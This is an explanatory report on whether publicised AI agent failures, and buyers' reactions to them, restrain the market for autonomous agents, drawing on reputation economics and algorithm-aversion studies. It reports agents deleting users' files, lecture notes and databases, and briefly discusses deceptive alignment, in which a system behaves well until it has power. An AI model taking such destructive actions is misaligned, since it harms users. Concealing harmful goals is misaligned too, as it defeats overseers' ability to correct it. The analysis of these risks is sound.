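# Publicised AI agent failures and their effect on demand

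## Why buyers' reactions to failures matter

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got the files back only because Dropbox, where he stored them, keeps old versions that Claude could not reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

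The press has reported many AI agent failures. Agents have wiped databases, promised customers things that the company never offered, and broken into other firms' computers. These reports may make buyers more cautious. If that caution is strong, lasting and quick enough to steer the market away from agents that work for long stretches with wide access and nobody checking, it can limit their use without a new law. Otherwise, restraint has to come from somewhere else, such as regulators or the developers themselves.

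### What an agent is, and who decides how free it is

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running code or answering a company's customers. A plain chatbot only produces text, and a person then decides what to do with it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines agentic AIs as those "capable and permitted to undertake complex actions with little supervision". The word "permitted" is important for buyers because, while the developer supplies the capability, whoever runs the agent grants much of the permission and can widen or narrow it in an afternoon without buying anything new.

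Coding agents write and run software on a developer's own computer. The developer can require approval before every command, or turn off the approval prompts and check the result afterwards. In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At about 466 files a second, nobody could have stepped in halfway, so a human check would have had to come before the command ran. Even that check might have failed. According to Cross, the user had told the agent to change only a test copy, but a Windows directory junction (a folder that silently points to another folder) led it into the real project.

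Open-ended autonomy means freedom to pursue broadly stated tasks for a long time, with wide access and without a person approving the steps. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case with two of these features, wide access and no approval. The agent could write to the production server, and it reportedly wiped a finished season. Supervised use means running the same agent with narrower access, or with a person approving or checking what it does. A mishap is an action by an agent that the user did not want and that harms the user or others. Examples include the deletion of a live database in 2025 by an agent from the coding service Replit, and the misleading advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger.

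A buyer who reads about an AI agent's failure can respond by buying less, or by continuing to pay for the same product and watching it more closely. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recommends roughly the second approach, advising companies to limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and prepare to recover from them. A company that follows this advice may still buy as much as before, so sales figures alone would not show its reaction, even if it had greatly reduced its agents' autonomy.

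### The dispute over competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treats AI agents as a population under natural selection. He borrows three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Agents meet these easily. Companies tune them for different jobs, build each version on the last and copy whatever sells. The formal backing is the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

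$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The change in AI agents' average freedom is the sum of two effects. The first is positive if freer agents spread more widely than restricted ones. The second is the change that sellers make between one version and the next, weighted by how widely each product spreads. Hendrycks in effect expects average freedom to rise. For bad publicity to make it fall instead, buyers would have to turn to more restricted agents, or sellers, fearing that they will, would have to restrict the next version.

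In Hendrycks's scenario, companies that give their AI agents more freedom outcompete those that hold back. Companies check an agent's output carefully at first, but after months or years in which nothing needs correcting, they drop the checks for efficiency. An agent that has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year is then asked to come up with a new campaign based on past successes. It may also get access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out such plans. Hendrycks grants that developers have some commercial reason to make models safer, but he thinks the desire for performance outweighs it.

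The story depends on a long stretch without trouble. A mishap would interrupt that stretch, and a mishap at another company might too, if people hear of it. Hendrycks himself gives an example of users rejecting an unsafe product. People stopped using Microsoft's Internet Explorer after it got a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack. But the browser also failed to display many websites properly, and rivals offered more features, so it is hard to say how many people left over security.

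*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shares the premise that a firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind firms that cede control, perhaps so far that it can no longer compete. Its more original point is that human buyers lose influence over the economy as AI takes on more work and decisions. Consumer choice steers an economy because people earn wages and spend them, and US consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. As AI replaces human labour, people have less to spend relative to the whole economy. As companies let AI choose suppliers and investments, fewer purchases depend on a human's decision. On this view, even if bad publicity sways human buyers today, it affects a shrinking share of purchases.

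Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will stay in control of AI, mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less critical work. In their example, a robot that was sent to get paperclips and stole them would be shut down and redesigned immediately.

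They do not think people will approve every step. Such approval, they say, either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor, which concedes a good part of Hendrycks's case. What they expect to survive is the middle ground: monitoring that calls in a person when something looks odd, circuit breakers that halt the system past a set threshold, access to only what the task requires, and actions that someone can undo. (Dropbox's old versions did the last of these for Baude, more or less by luck.)

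Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads on safety; Cruise was more aggressive and was about to close when they wrote; Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused the difference. It may have, but they also say Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which a regulator took away. The case shows that unsafe products can fail commercially, but it is much weaker evidence that buyers would have made them fail without a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that consumers generally find it hard to judge safety, and that industries from steamboats to meatpacking raced to the bottom until regulation made companies bear the costs.

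Grace (2022) made an earlier version of the case against Hendrycks's picture in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She questions how much goal-seeking buyers want. A system that hunts for every possible way to advance its objective is useful up to a point, after which its surprises do more harm than good. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that an unreliable agent is worth less because it does the job worse, but that a perfectly reliable one is also worth less if the buyer cannot tell that it is reliable. News of a mishap can lower the value of reliable agents as well as unreliable ones.

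Grace qualifies all this by noting that AI might be useful enough for companies to accept the loss of trust. She adds that the market's preferred level of agency is probably still higher than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer her point by point, contending that existing work already deals with her objections or that a slightly different statement of the argument for risk avoids them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputing that safety worries will keep advanced AI from spreading quickly.

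The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Hendrycks accepts that safety has some commercial value, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can put cautious companies at a disadvantage. They disagree about whether a company loses more from an agent's errors than it saves by not checking for them. The answer depends heavily on who bears the loss. Baude had every reason to be more careful after losing his own files, but a company whose agent damages a stranger's systems has less reason to be, unless it faces a court case or bad press. Companies' current behaviour doesn't show whether the losses or the savings are larger. According to a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, the fact that many developers are building AI very fast does not show that going fast is the best selfish strategy. Customers who stop checking their agents may likewise be making a mistake,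 which bad publicity might correct.

### From a mishap to a changed product

Buyers can discipline the market only if several steps happen in order. An agent causes a mishap, and someone makes it public. Buyers change their beliefs, then change what they buy or how they use it, and sellers change what they offer in response. This process is called reputational feedback, and it can fail at any step.

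Some agent failures may never become public. A company whose agent has lost its customers' data is unlikely to want to advertise it, and some victims never find out what happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, draws on news reports, so it leans towards the vivid stories journalists prefer. For example, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also quoted Claude's apology to Baude. An agent that gets one invoice in two hundred slightly wrong could do more damage without ever making the news.

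Once a story is out, readers have to decide whether to blame the model, the product built on it, the firm using it, the user, or AI agents in general. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an agent may be reckless because of poor design or because it matches a reckless user, and a short news item rarely makes clear which. Sometimes the item gets basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, described the coding tool Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", though Cursor was another firm's product running Anthropic's model. Courts can decide who is legally liable, but a ruling against the firm using a chatbot need not hurt whoever built it. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's advice, a case that the Hitachi Research Institute cites as a typical AI risk.

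Narayanan and Kapoor think attribution explains why some industries learn from failures and others don't. After a car crash, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still argue over what the harm is and what caused it. When an agent deletes a database, the harm seems easier to trace, as with a car crash. But buyers may still respond by distrusting every agent on the market. This is called spillover, which is damage to sellers or products that had no part in the failure. It could reduce the use of agents overall without giving any single seller a reason to be more careful, since careful sellers would suffer with the rest.

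Buyers are easy to sway in either direction because they have little other information about agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, whose co-authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind. A buyer who sees only accuracy scores cannot tell how serious an agent's failures are, only how often it succeeds.

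A publicised failure can change what buyers believe about an agent without changing what they buy. The person who worries about the agent may not be the one who signs the contract. Competitors may be using the same product to work faster, or there may be no better-behaved agent for sale. The buyer can also keep the agent and turn on more checks.

For buyers' reactions to influence them, sellers have to notice lost sales in a growing market and connect them with the freedom they give their agents. Formal models of reputation show when it is then profitable to restrict that freedom. A seller might instead add a good undo button, which makes each mishap less harmful and might well persuade customers to let the agent run unattended for longer.

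How much reputational feedback can do depends on its strength, durability and speed. Strength is how much buyers change their behaviour, which may be a great deal or only a few more clicks on "approve". Durability is how long the change lasts. Speed is how soon it comes relative to new product releases. If buyers take a year to turn against an agent and the seller replaces it after four months, the agent is no longer on sale when they react. They may hold its failures against its successor, or they may assume that the new version has fixed the problem. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives one reason to expect that buyers will have enough time to react. New abilities reach the economy slowly, because companies must first build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulators.

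Durability may be the hardest of these to achieve, because success undermines it. If buyers react, sellers improve their agents and mishaps become rare, a long quiet period follows. According to Hendrycks, this is when companies decide that checking is a waste of money.

### Broad permission and endless goals

People use "open-ended" for two different properties of an agent. One is broad permission to act, with access to many files and accounts, for a long time, without approval. The other is a goal with no end point. In Baude's case, Claude had broad permission but a finite task, renumbering pages, and the harm came from what it could access while doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program with the opposite combination. It learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race, but it had no access to anything outside the game.

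Grace uses a thermostat to show how differently two systems could act on equally modest-sounding instructions. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off. One that prioritised keeping the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit above everything else, and took every good opportunity to do so, might go on to upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire. She doubts that economic pressure favours the second kind of system, partly because people rarely plan a hundred years ahead and so have limited reason to train systems with very long-term goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations.

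The two properties can occur together. Hendrycks imagines companies moving from commands like "make this layout more efficient" to "find new ways to make money", which has no natural stopping point and almost requires wide access. But the buyer controls only the instruction and the access. The system's training, which the buyer cannot inspect, determines whether it pursues the aim without limit or does a reasonable amount and stops.

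Buyers can see and set an agent's permissions, and nearly all the evidence on how they react to mishaps concerns permissions. Evidence that they tighten access after a scare would not show that the market selects against agents with endless goals. The market might do so indirectly, if those agents cause more visible trouble. A harder case is what AI researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use and does harm only once it has enough power. Until then, there would be no mishap to report, and buyers would have good reason to give the system more access.

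## When a bad reputation changes what sellers offer

Most economic work on reputation starts from the premise that losing a customer hurts a seller only if that customer would have been profitable. An AI company that cares only about money will therefore restrict its agents to avoid bad publicity only if it expects the publicity to cost it more in future profit than the less restricted agents would bring in.

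### The price of keeping a promise

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, customers cannot tell good quality from bad before they buy, but they talk to one another for free, so everyone soon hears about a firm that cheats and nobody trusts it with a high-quality order again. Under ordinary competition, this is not enough to keep firms honest. The price falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing by giving them up. It earns more if it makes a low-quality version, sells it once at the price of the good one, and leaves the market.

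The remedy is a price above cost. Suppose an honest firm earns a profit of *H* every period and a cheating firm earns *C* once. With an interest rate of *r* per period, honesty pays if

$$\frac{C}{H} < \frac{1+r}{r}$$

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so a firm stays honest as long as cheating brings in less than 21 times the profit from one honest period. Klein and Leffler compare the price premium to "protection money" paid by customers. New firms cannot drive this premium down by charging less, because customers take a low price as a sign of low quality. They compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, expensive signs or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. The spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

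For an AI agent, the shoddy version would be one that its maker sells as safe but has barely tested, or one that can delete far more than customers realise. Klein and Leffler describe several conditions that affect whether a seller resists the temptation to offer it. Cheating is more attractive when buyers forget, or when new buyers never heard about past cheating, so the extra profit on each sale must be larger to deter it. Expected growth makes cheating less attractive because a growing firm has more future business to lose. Both conditions plausibly hold for agents. A seller that loses money today may therefore still have a lot to protect if it expects to profit later. A start-up about to run out of cash is closer to their case of a firm in its last period, which has no future sales to lose.

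Klein and Leffler's theory fits AI agents imperfectly. In their model, the firm cheats on purpose and customers always find out, whereas a careless agent may run for a year without harming anyone. Many buyers also want an agent with more autonomy and know what they are getting, so the theory applies better to hidden carelessness than to autonomy that the customer asked for.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added the cost of acquiring a good name in the first place. Nobody trusts a new firm, so it has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until customers learn better. The extra that it charges later repays this early loss. His earlier version of the paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), derives the price of a product of quality *q* as

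$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q) - c(q_0)]$$

where *c* is the cost of production and *q*₀ is the lowest quality on the market. As an illustration, suppose a careful agent costs $100 a period to provide, a careless one costs $60, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The careful agent then sells for $104. A new seller loses $40 in its first period and earns $4 in every later one, which at 10% interest is worth exactly $40. An established seller that turned careless would make $44 once. By staying careful it makes $4 now and in every later period, which is also worth $44. At any lower price, the seller would do better to use up its good name.

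The extra is $4 only if customers notice poor quality after a single period. Shapiro also considers the case where they notice it only some of the time. If the chance of noticing is one in ten per period, the extra rises tenfold, to $40, and the careful agent has to sell for $140. This is a serious problem for agents, because carelessness may be invisible until something goes wrong. Customers may not be willing to pay $40 more for care they cannot see, in which case nobody supplies it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argues more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay.

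A legal minimum standard reduces the extra that buyers pay for a reputable seller's product. If the law banned the $60 agent and the worst legal one cost $80, a seller would save less by cheating, and the extra would fall from $4 to $2. Shapiro finds that such a standard helps customers who want high quality and hurts some who would have preferred the cheap product. Regulation can therefore complement reputation, though people often present the two as alternatives.

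### Shared names and disposable names

Klein and Leffler note that if customers don't know whose product failed, every firm in the industry loses sales. Suppose ten sellers of equal size offer agents, and one mishap costs them a combined $20 million in profit. If buyers blame all agents equally, each seller loses $2 million, including the one at fault. Each seller therefore has a tenth of the incentive to take care that it would have if it bore the whole loss from its own mishaps.

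Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, studied how a shared reputation forms and why it can stay bad. In the model, which the 1993 working paper of the same title sets out in detail, a customer meets a supplier and offers one of two tasks. The more efficient task goes badly wrong if the supplier cheats, and the other is safer. This is close to the choice between letting an agent run freely and supervising it. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever pays. The customer only sometimes learns of a supplier's past cheating, and otherwise has to go by how suppliers in general behave.

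In the simplest case, an opportunist stays honest if

$$G < x\,\delta\,(B-b)$$

Here *G* is the gain from cheating once, *x* is the chance that a later customer finds out, *δ* is the weight the supplier gives to the future, and *B* − *b* is how much more the supplier earns from the trusted task than from the safer one. When most suppliers are honest, customers offer the trusted task to anyone with a clean record, so a clean record is worth keeping. If most suppliers cheat, customers distrust even those with clean records and offer everyone the safer task, so an opportunist loses nothing by cheating. Both outcomes can be stable under the same conditions, and which one occurs depends on the group's history.

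A single bad period can permanently shift the group from honesty to cheating. Those who cheated already have bad records, so they keep cheating. Customers can't distinguish newcomers from these cheaters, so newcomers inherit the suspicion, find cheating more profitable than honesty, and cheat too. Tirole says they suffer from the "original sin" of their elders. In his example, a one-period crackdown does not undo the damage, though he notes that he has no general proof that trust is easier to lose than to regain.

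Tirole's suppliers are individuals, such as officials or, in another version of the model, workers in a firm. Applying the theory to rival AI companies stretches it, because a firm can protect its reputation by dismissing bad workers but an AI company can't remove its competitors. Distrust of a whole group is more reasonable, though, when its members share components. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says that over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers of the underlying models. A buyer who reads about one agent's failure has some reason to worry about another agent that runs on the same model.

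A seller may also try to escape a bad reputation by changing identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents that handle customers' money under identities not linked to a real person or company, as can happen on a blockchain. Such an agent earns a fee on the money it handles. At any time it can steal part of the money instead, then either start again under a new identity or continue with a damaged record. A better reputation attracts more money, which makes honesty more profitable but also means there is more to steal.

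When reputations change very slowly and the agent has put down no deposit, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if the agent's fee is less than the share it can steal multiplied by one minus the weight it gives to the next period. In the paper's standard case, the agent can steal 70% and earns a 6% fee. If it values the next period at 90% of the present, the result is 7%, which is more than the fee, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. If it values the next period at 95%, the result is only 3.5%, so a better reputation makes the agent more honest.

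A well-known AI company cannot vanish like this, and a mishap isn't theft, but the company can retire the version that failed and release another. Gatta and colleagues find that theft is generally profitable in more situations when the agent keeps part of its old standing than when it starts from nothing. A new version from a well-known company has much the same advantage, since it keeps the brand and the existing customers.

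### The buyer's choice

How much profit a seller loses after a mishap depends on what buyers do when they read about it. In an invented example, an agent working without supervision saves its buyer $50 per task, after paying for the agent, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $10, so the buyer gains $40 on average. Supervision reduces the saving to $30, because somebody has to spend time checking, and reduces the chance of the loss to 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then $1, and the buyer gains $29 on average. A buyer who believes these figures lets the agent run unsupervised.

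Bad news raises the chance of loss that the buyer believes in. The table assumes that supervision always removes nine tenths of it.

| Believed chance of loss without supervision | Net gain, unsupervised | Net gain, supervised | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $40 | $29 | Unsupervised |
| 1 in 4,500 | $28 | $28 | Either |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$50 | $20 | Supervised |
| About 1 in 333 | −$250 | $0 | Supervised or none |
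| 1 in 200 | −$450 | −$20 | None |

The belief has to roughly double before the buyer starts supervising the agent, and rise about thirtyfold before the buyer stops using it. Between those two points, the buyer supervises and the seller keeps the customer. News therefore changes how people use agents well before it makes them stop using them, at least as long as supervision is cheap and works.

Supervision may not work that well. In general, the buyer switches to it when the believed chance of loss passes

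$$p^* = \frac{S_u - S_s}{(1-k)\,L}$$

where *S*ᵤ and *S*ₛ are the savings without and with supervision, *L* is the loss, and *k* is the share of the risk that remains under supervision. With the savings above, supervision has to remove at least 40% of the risk to be worth choosing at any level of worry. If approval has become rubber-stamping and removes only 10%, the buyer goes straight from unsupervised use to none, at 1 in 2,000. Poor supervision makes an outright loss of sales more likely, which gives sellers a commercial reason to build good controls.

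Suppose that better models raise the unsupervised saving to $100, while the supervised saving stays at $30 because people cannot check the work any faster. The buyer then switches to supervision when the chance reaches about 1 in 1,290, so it takes a much worse reputation to make the buyer supervise the agent. The switching point depends on the gap between the two savings. If checking also got faster and the supervised saving rose by $50, to $80, the buyer would still switch at 1 in 4,500, but would keep using the agent until the chance reached 1 in 125, so bad news would have less effect on sales.

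Two simplifications in the calculation work in opposite directions. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a sure loss of $10, but most people are more averse to risk than that, as Clatterbuck and colleagues document. A small firm that a $100,000 loss would bankrupt should start supervising sooner. The calculation also assumes that the buyer bears the whole loss. A buyer who bears only a tenth of it, while customers or strangers bear the rest, switches to supervision only when the risk reaches 1 in 450.

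### What one report tells a buyer

A news report should change a buyer's belief that an agent is dangerous only to the extent that the report is more likely to appear when the agent is dangerous than when it is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the size of this change depends on how many tasks the agent has done, which the report almost never includes.

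Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is good, causing a loss in 1 of every 10,000 unsupervised tasks, and a 10% chance that it is bad, causing one in 1,000. (These figures are also invented.) The average is about 1 in 5,260, slightly better than the level at which supervision wins. Then a newspaper reports that the agent has caused a loss. If all customers together have run *n* tasks, and the press would have reported any loss, the rule gives

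$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{1-0.999^{\,n}}{1-0.9999^{\,n}}$$

The last fraction is the probability of at least one loss with a bad agent divided by the probability with a good one. After 1,000 tasks it is about 6.6, because a bad agent would probably have caused a loss by then and a good one probably wouldn't. The buyer's estimate of the chance that the agent is bad rises from 10% to 42%, the believed chance of loss rises to about 1 in 2,070, and the buyer starts supervising. After 100,000 tasks, the fraction is almost exactly 1. Even a good agent would nearly always have caused a loss by then, so the buyer learns almost nothing from the report.

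Buyers rarely know how many tasks the agent has done. A buyer who thinks 1,000 and 100,000 are equally likely would expect a loss in about 1 in 4,390 tasks, which is just high enough to make them switch. A full count could even reassure the buyer. If they learned that the agent had done 10,000 tasks and caused exactly one loss, the chance that it was bad would fall from 10% to about 1 in 7,300.

The example also shows that the news may change buyers' behaviour very little. A buyer who saves $100 by using the agent unsupervised would continue to do so at 1 in 2,070. In the original case, a buyer who became certain that the agent was bad would still buy it and supervise it, because 1 in 1,000 is well below the 1 in 333 at which buying stops.

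Real readers don't calculate like this, and experiments measure how they do react. The example also leaves out another way a report can be informative. Someone who thought an agent would never disobey a direct order learns a lot from one case where it did, however many tasks went well.

Public databases of failures do not show how often AI agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents. Among the records in which a generative AI system itself acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those where a person had to approve the agent's actions and 54% of those where the agent had full autonomy. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this difference as evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because they do not know how many agents of each kind are in use and the records come from different sources.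 Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker usually involve real harm, and they account for only two records in the approval group, against 33 in the fully autonomous group. Many other records are researchers' demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. NASA likewise states that nobody can use the reports in its voluntary aviation reporting system, which Kumar and colleagues take as a precedent, to estimate how often incidents happen.

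Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and found that 115 were duplicates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar problem with the OECD's incident monitor. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, but articles about an event may keep appearing for months or years. One failure can therefore produce several entries, just as several headlines a buyer sees may be about the same failure.

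Trout and colleagues try to estimate the rate of incidents by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage. They find usage rising faster than incidents, though the data are noisy. If that is right, the number of alarming stories can grow while the average task becomes safer. But Trout and colleagues think the worst failures are becoming more severe, because agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. They also estimate that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. Even good data would therefore go out of date quickly, since last year's loss rate would describe agents that did much shorter jobs.

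The companies that make and run agents have much better information than the public databases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these companies can collect activity logs and system details that the databases lack. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose that developers publish track records, such as the percentage of flights that users of an AI travel assistant missed. They base this on the American rule that requires retirement plans to show savers each fund's past returns beside a market benchmark. A careful seller would gain from publishing such figures if buyers believed them, but a careless one would prefer that nobody collected them.

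### The seller's choice

Consider a seller deciding whether to loosen its agent's limits, for example by letting it run commands without approval. This brings in some extra profit each month. It also adds a chance *h* per month of a mishap that the old limits would have prevented. With probability π, the press reports the mishap and buyers blame the seller. The seller then loses ℓ in profit in the first month, and a share *d* of the loss survives from each month to the next. The losses add up to ℓ + *d*ℓ + *d*²ℓ and so on, which comes to ℓ/(1−*d*). Loosening the limits is unprofitable if the monthly gain *g* is less than the expected loss:

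$$g < \frac{h\,\pi\,\ell}{1-d}$$

Suppose a seller has a 10% chance of a mishap each month, and each mishap has a 50% chance of becoming public and being blamed on the seller, which would cut profit by $10 million in the first month. If half the loss fades each month, one publicised mishap costs a total of $20 million. The expected loss is then $1 million a month, so the risk outweighs any monthly gain smaller than that. If it takes six months for half the loss to fade, the mishap costs about $92 million and the threshold rises to about $4.6 million. A scandal that costs twice as much at first but fades within weeks may therefore deter sellers less than a smaller one that buyers remember for a year.

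This calculation can include the ideas from the economic models. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how large the monthly gain must be for the seller to change the old limits. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | Half the loss fades each month | Half fades in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.0m | $4.6m |
| The seller's business grows 5% a month, and the loss with it | $1.1m | $7.7m |
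| A new version clears the seller's name after four months | $0.9m | $1.7m |
| Buyers spread the blame evenly over ten equal sellers | $0.1m | $0.5m |

Growth helps a lot when buyers have long memories but otherwise hardly helps. A new version removes most of the benefit of a long memory. Shared blame does the most damage, and is a realistic worry when several firms contribute to one agent and buyers cannot tell whose part failed.

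The chance of publicity also differs between sellers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases, which depend on the press, over-represent large English-speaking companies. A famous developer may have to assume that any serious mishap will reach the news. If an obscure firm's chance of exposure is 5%, its threshold in the starting case falls from $1 million to $100,000, so it can profitably take risks that the famous developer cannot. If many buyers care mainly about price, such firms could take business from the careful ones.

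The $10 million is the most doubtful number. In the buyer's example, customers who became worried mostly kept paying and supervised the agent, so the seller's lost profit could be close to zero. The loss could be larger if customers run fewer tasks because people have to check them, which matters to a seller that charges by the task, or if they move to a competitor whose agent is easier to control. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) shows how movement between sellers can reward quality even if customers judge it imperfectly after using the product. Better firms lose fewer dissatisfied customers and gain more new ones through word of mouth. This can restrain autonomy only if a safer agent is on sale and does the job about as well.

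As agents become more capable, the seller also gains more from loosening their limits. When an unsupervised task saves the customer $100 rather than $50, the customer will pay more for an agent that can work alone. For the seller's incentive to loosen limits to stay the same, the expected loss from bad publicity must grow just as fast.

Besides adding an undo button, a seller that fears the loss can keep mishaps quiet, for instance by settling privately with victims, which lowers π. It can also pay compensation so that customers forgive it sooner, which lowers ℓ and *d*. A disclaimer might protect it in court, though Clatterbuck and colleagues expect disclaimers to reduce customers' trust in it. Narrowing the agent's access would lower *h*, but so would training the agent better without restricting it further.

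## Experiments and user studies of reactions to failure

Psychologists were studying how people react to machines' mistakes long before AI agents were on sale. Their best-known finding is that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do. By contrast, recent studies of people who use AI every day find that most keep using it despite having seen many failures.

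### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They had to predict from real applications how well past students had done, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, another made 15 predictions and saw its own results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's.

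People would have earned $1.78 on average by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves, but those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. Across all five experiments, people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it perform better.

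The pattern held when the alternative was another participant's predictions, and also in a different task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It was a little weaker among people who had seen the model do better, for whom the drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had not seen the model's results trusted it more than they trusted themselves, so the term "algorithm aversion" wrongly suggests a dislike of algorithms as such. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports three experiments on when people let an algorithm decide for them, notes that researchers now dispute the idea of a default reluctance. How people react to visible errors is a separate question, and the one that matters for publicised failures.

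The design probably overstates how readily buyers of AI agents would stop using them. Participants entered their own predictions whichever option they chose, so the model saved them no work and they lost only accuracy by dropping it. They also had to accept all of the model's predictions or none of them.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told 288 people that a model's predictions of school students' test rankings were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

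In another experiment, the amount of control people had over a model made little difference to whether they used it: 71% used a model they could adjust by 10 percentiles and 68% used one they could adjust by 2, compared with 47% for a model they could not adjust. Those who could move predictions by 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average. In a final experiment with 818 people, those who had been able to adjust the model kept more confidence in it after seeing its errors and were more willing to continue using it.

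If this carries over to AI agents, a seller may be able to keep worried customers with a very small concession, comparable to letting people move a prediction by 2 percentiles, which barely changes the result. An approval prompt that people click through by habit might reassure customers in the same way without making them much safer, because the agent would be almost as free to act as before.

### From one AI system to others

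A news report usually concerns somebody else's agent, so its effect on a buyer depends on how far the buyer generalises from that agent to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reported 13 studies of this with 3,724 people. Some of the studies used real news articles. The researchers told participants about a mistake made by an algorithm or a person in a government service, such as the allocation of disability benefits, then measured how far they expected the same of a different algorithm or person.

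People generalised failures more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. Longoni and colleagues think this is because people see AI systems as much alike, just as they tend to see members of any group they don't belong to. But government agencies buy systems from different contractors or build their own, so the systems may have little in common. Many AI agents share an underlying model, but a seller could still reduce the damage from another agent's publicised failure by showing customers how its own agent differs.

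Government services are an unusual market because a citizen can't choose which algorithm handles a claim, only whether to apply, whereas a company that distrusts one agent can try another. Longoni and colleagues also review earlier research in which people were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. People might therefore blame a firm fairly little when its customer-service agent causes harm, and put some of the blame on AI in general.

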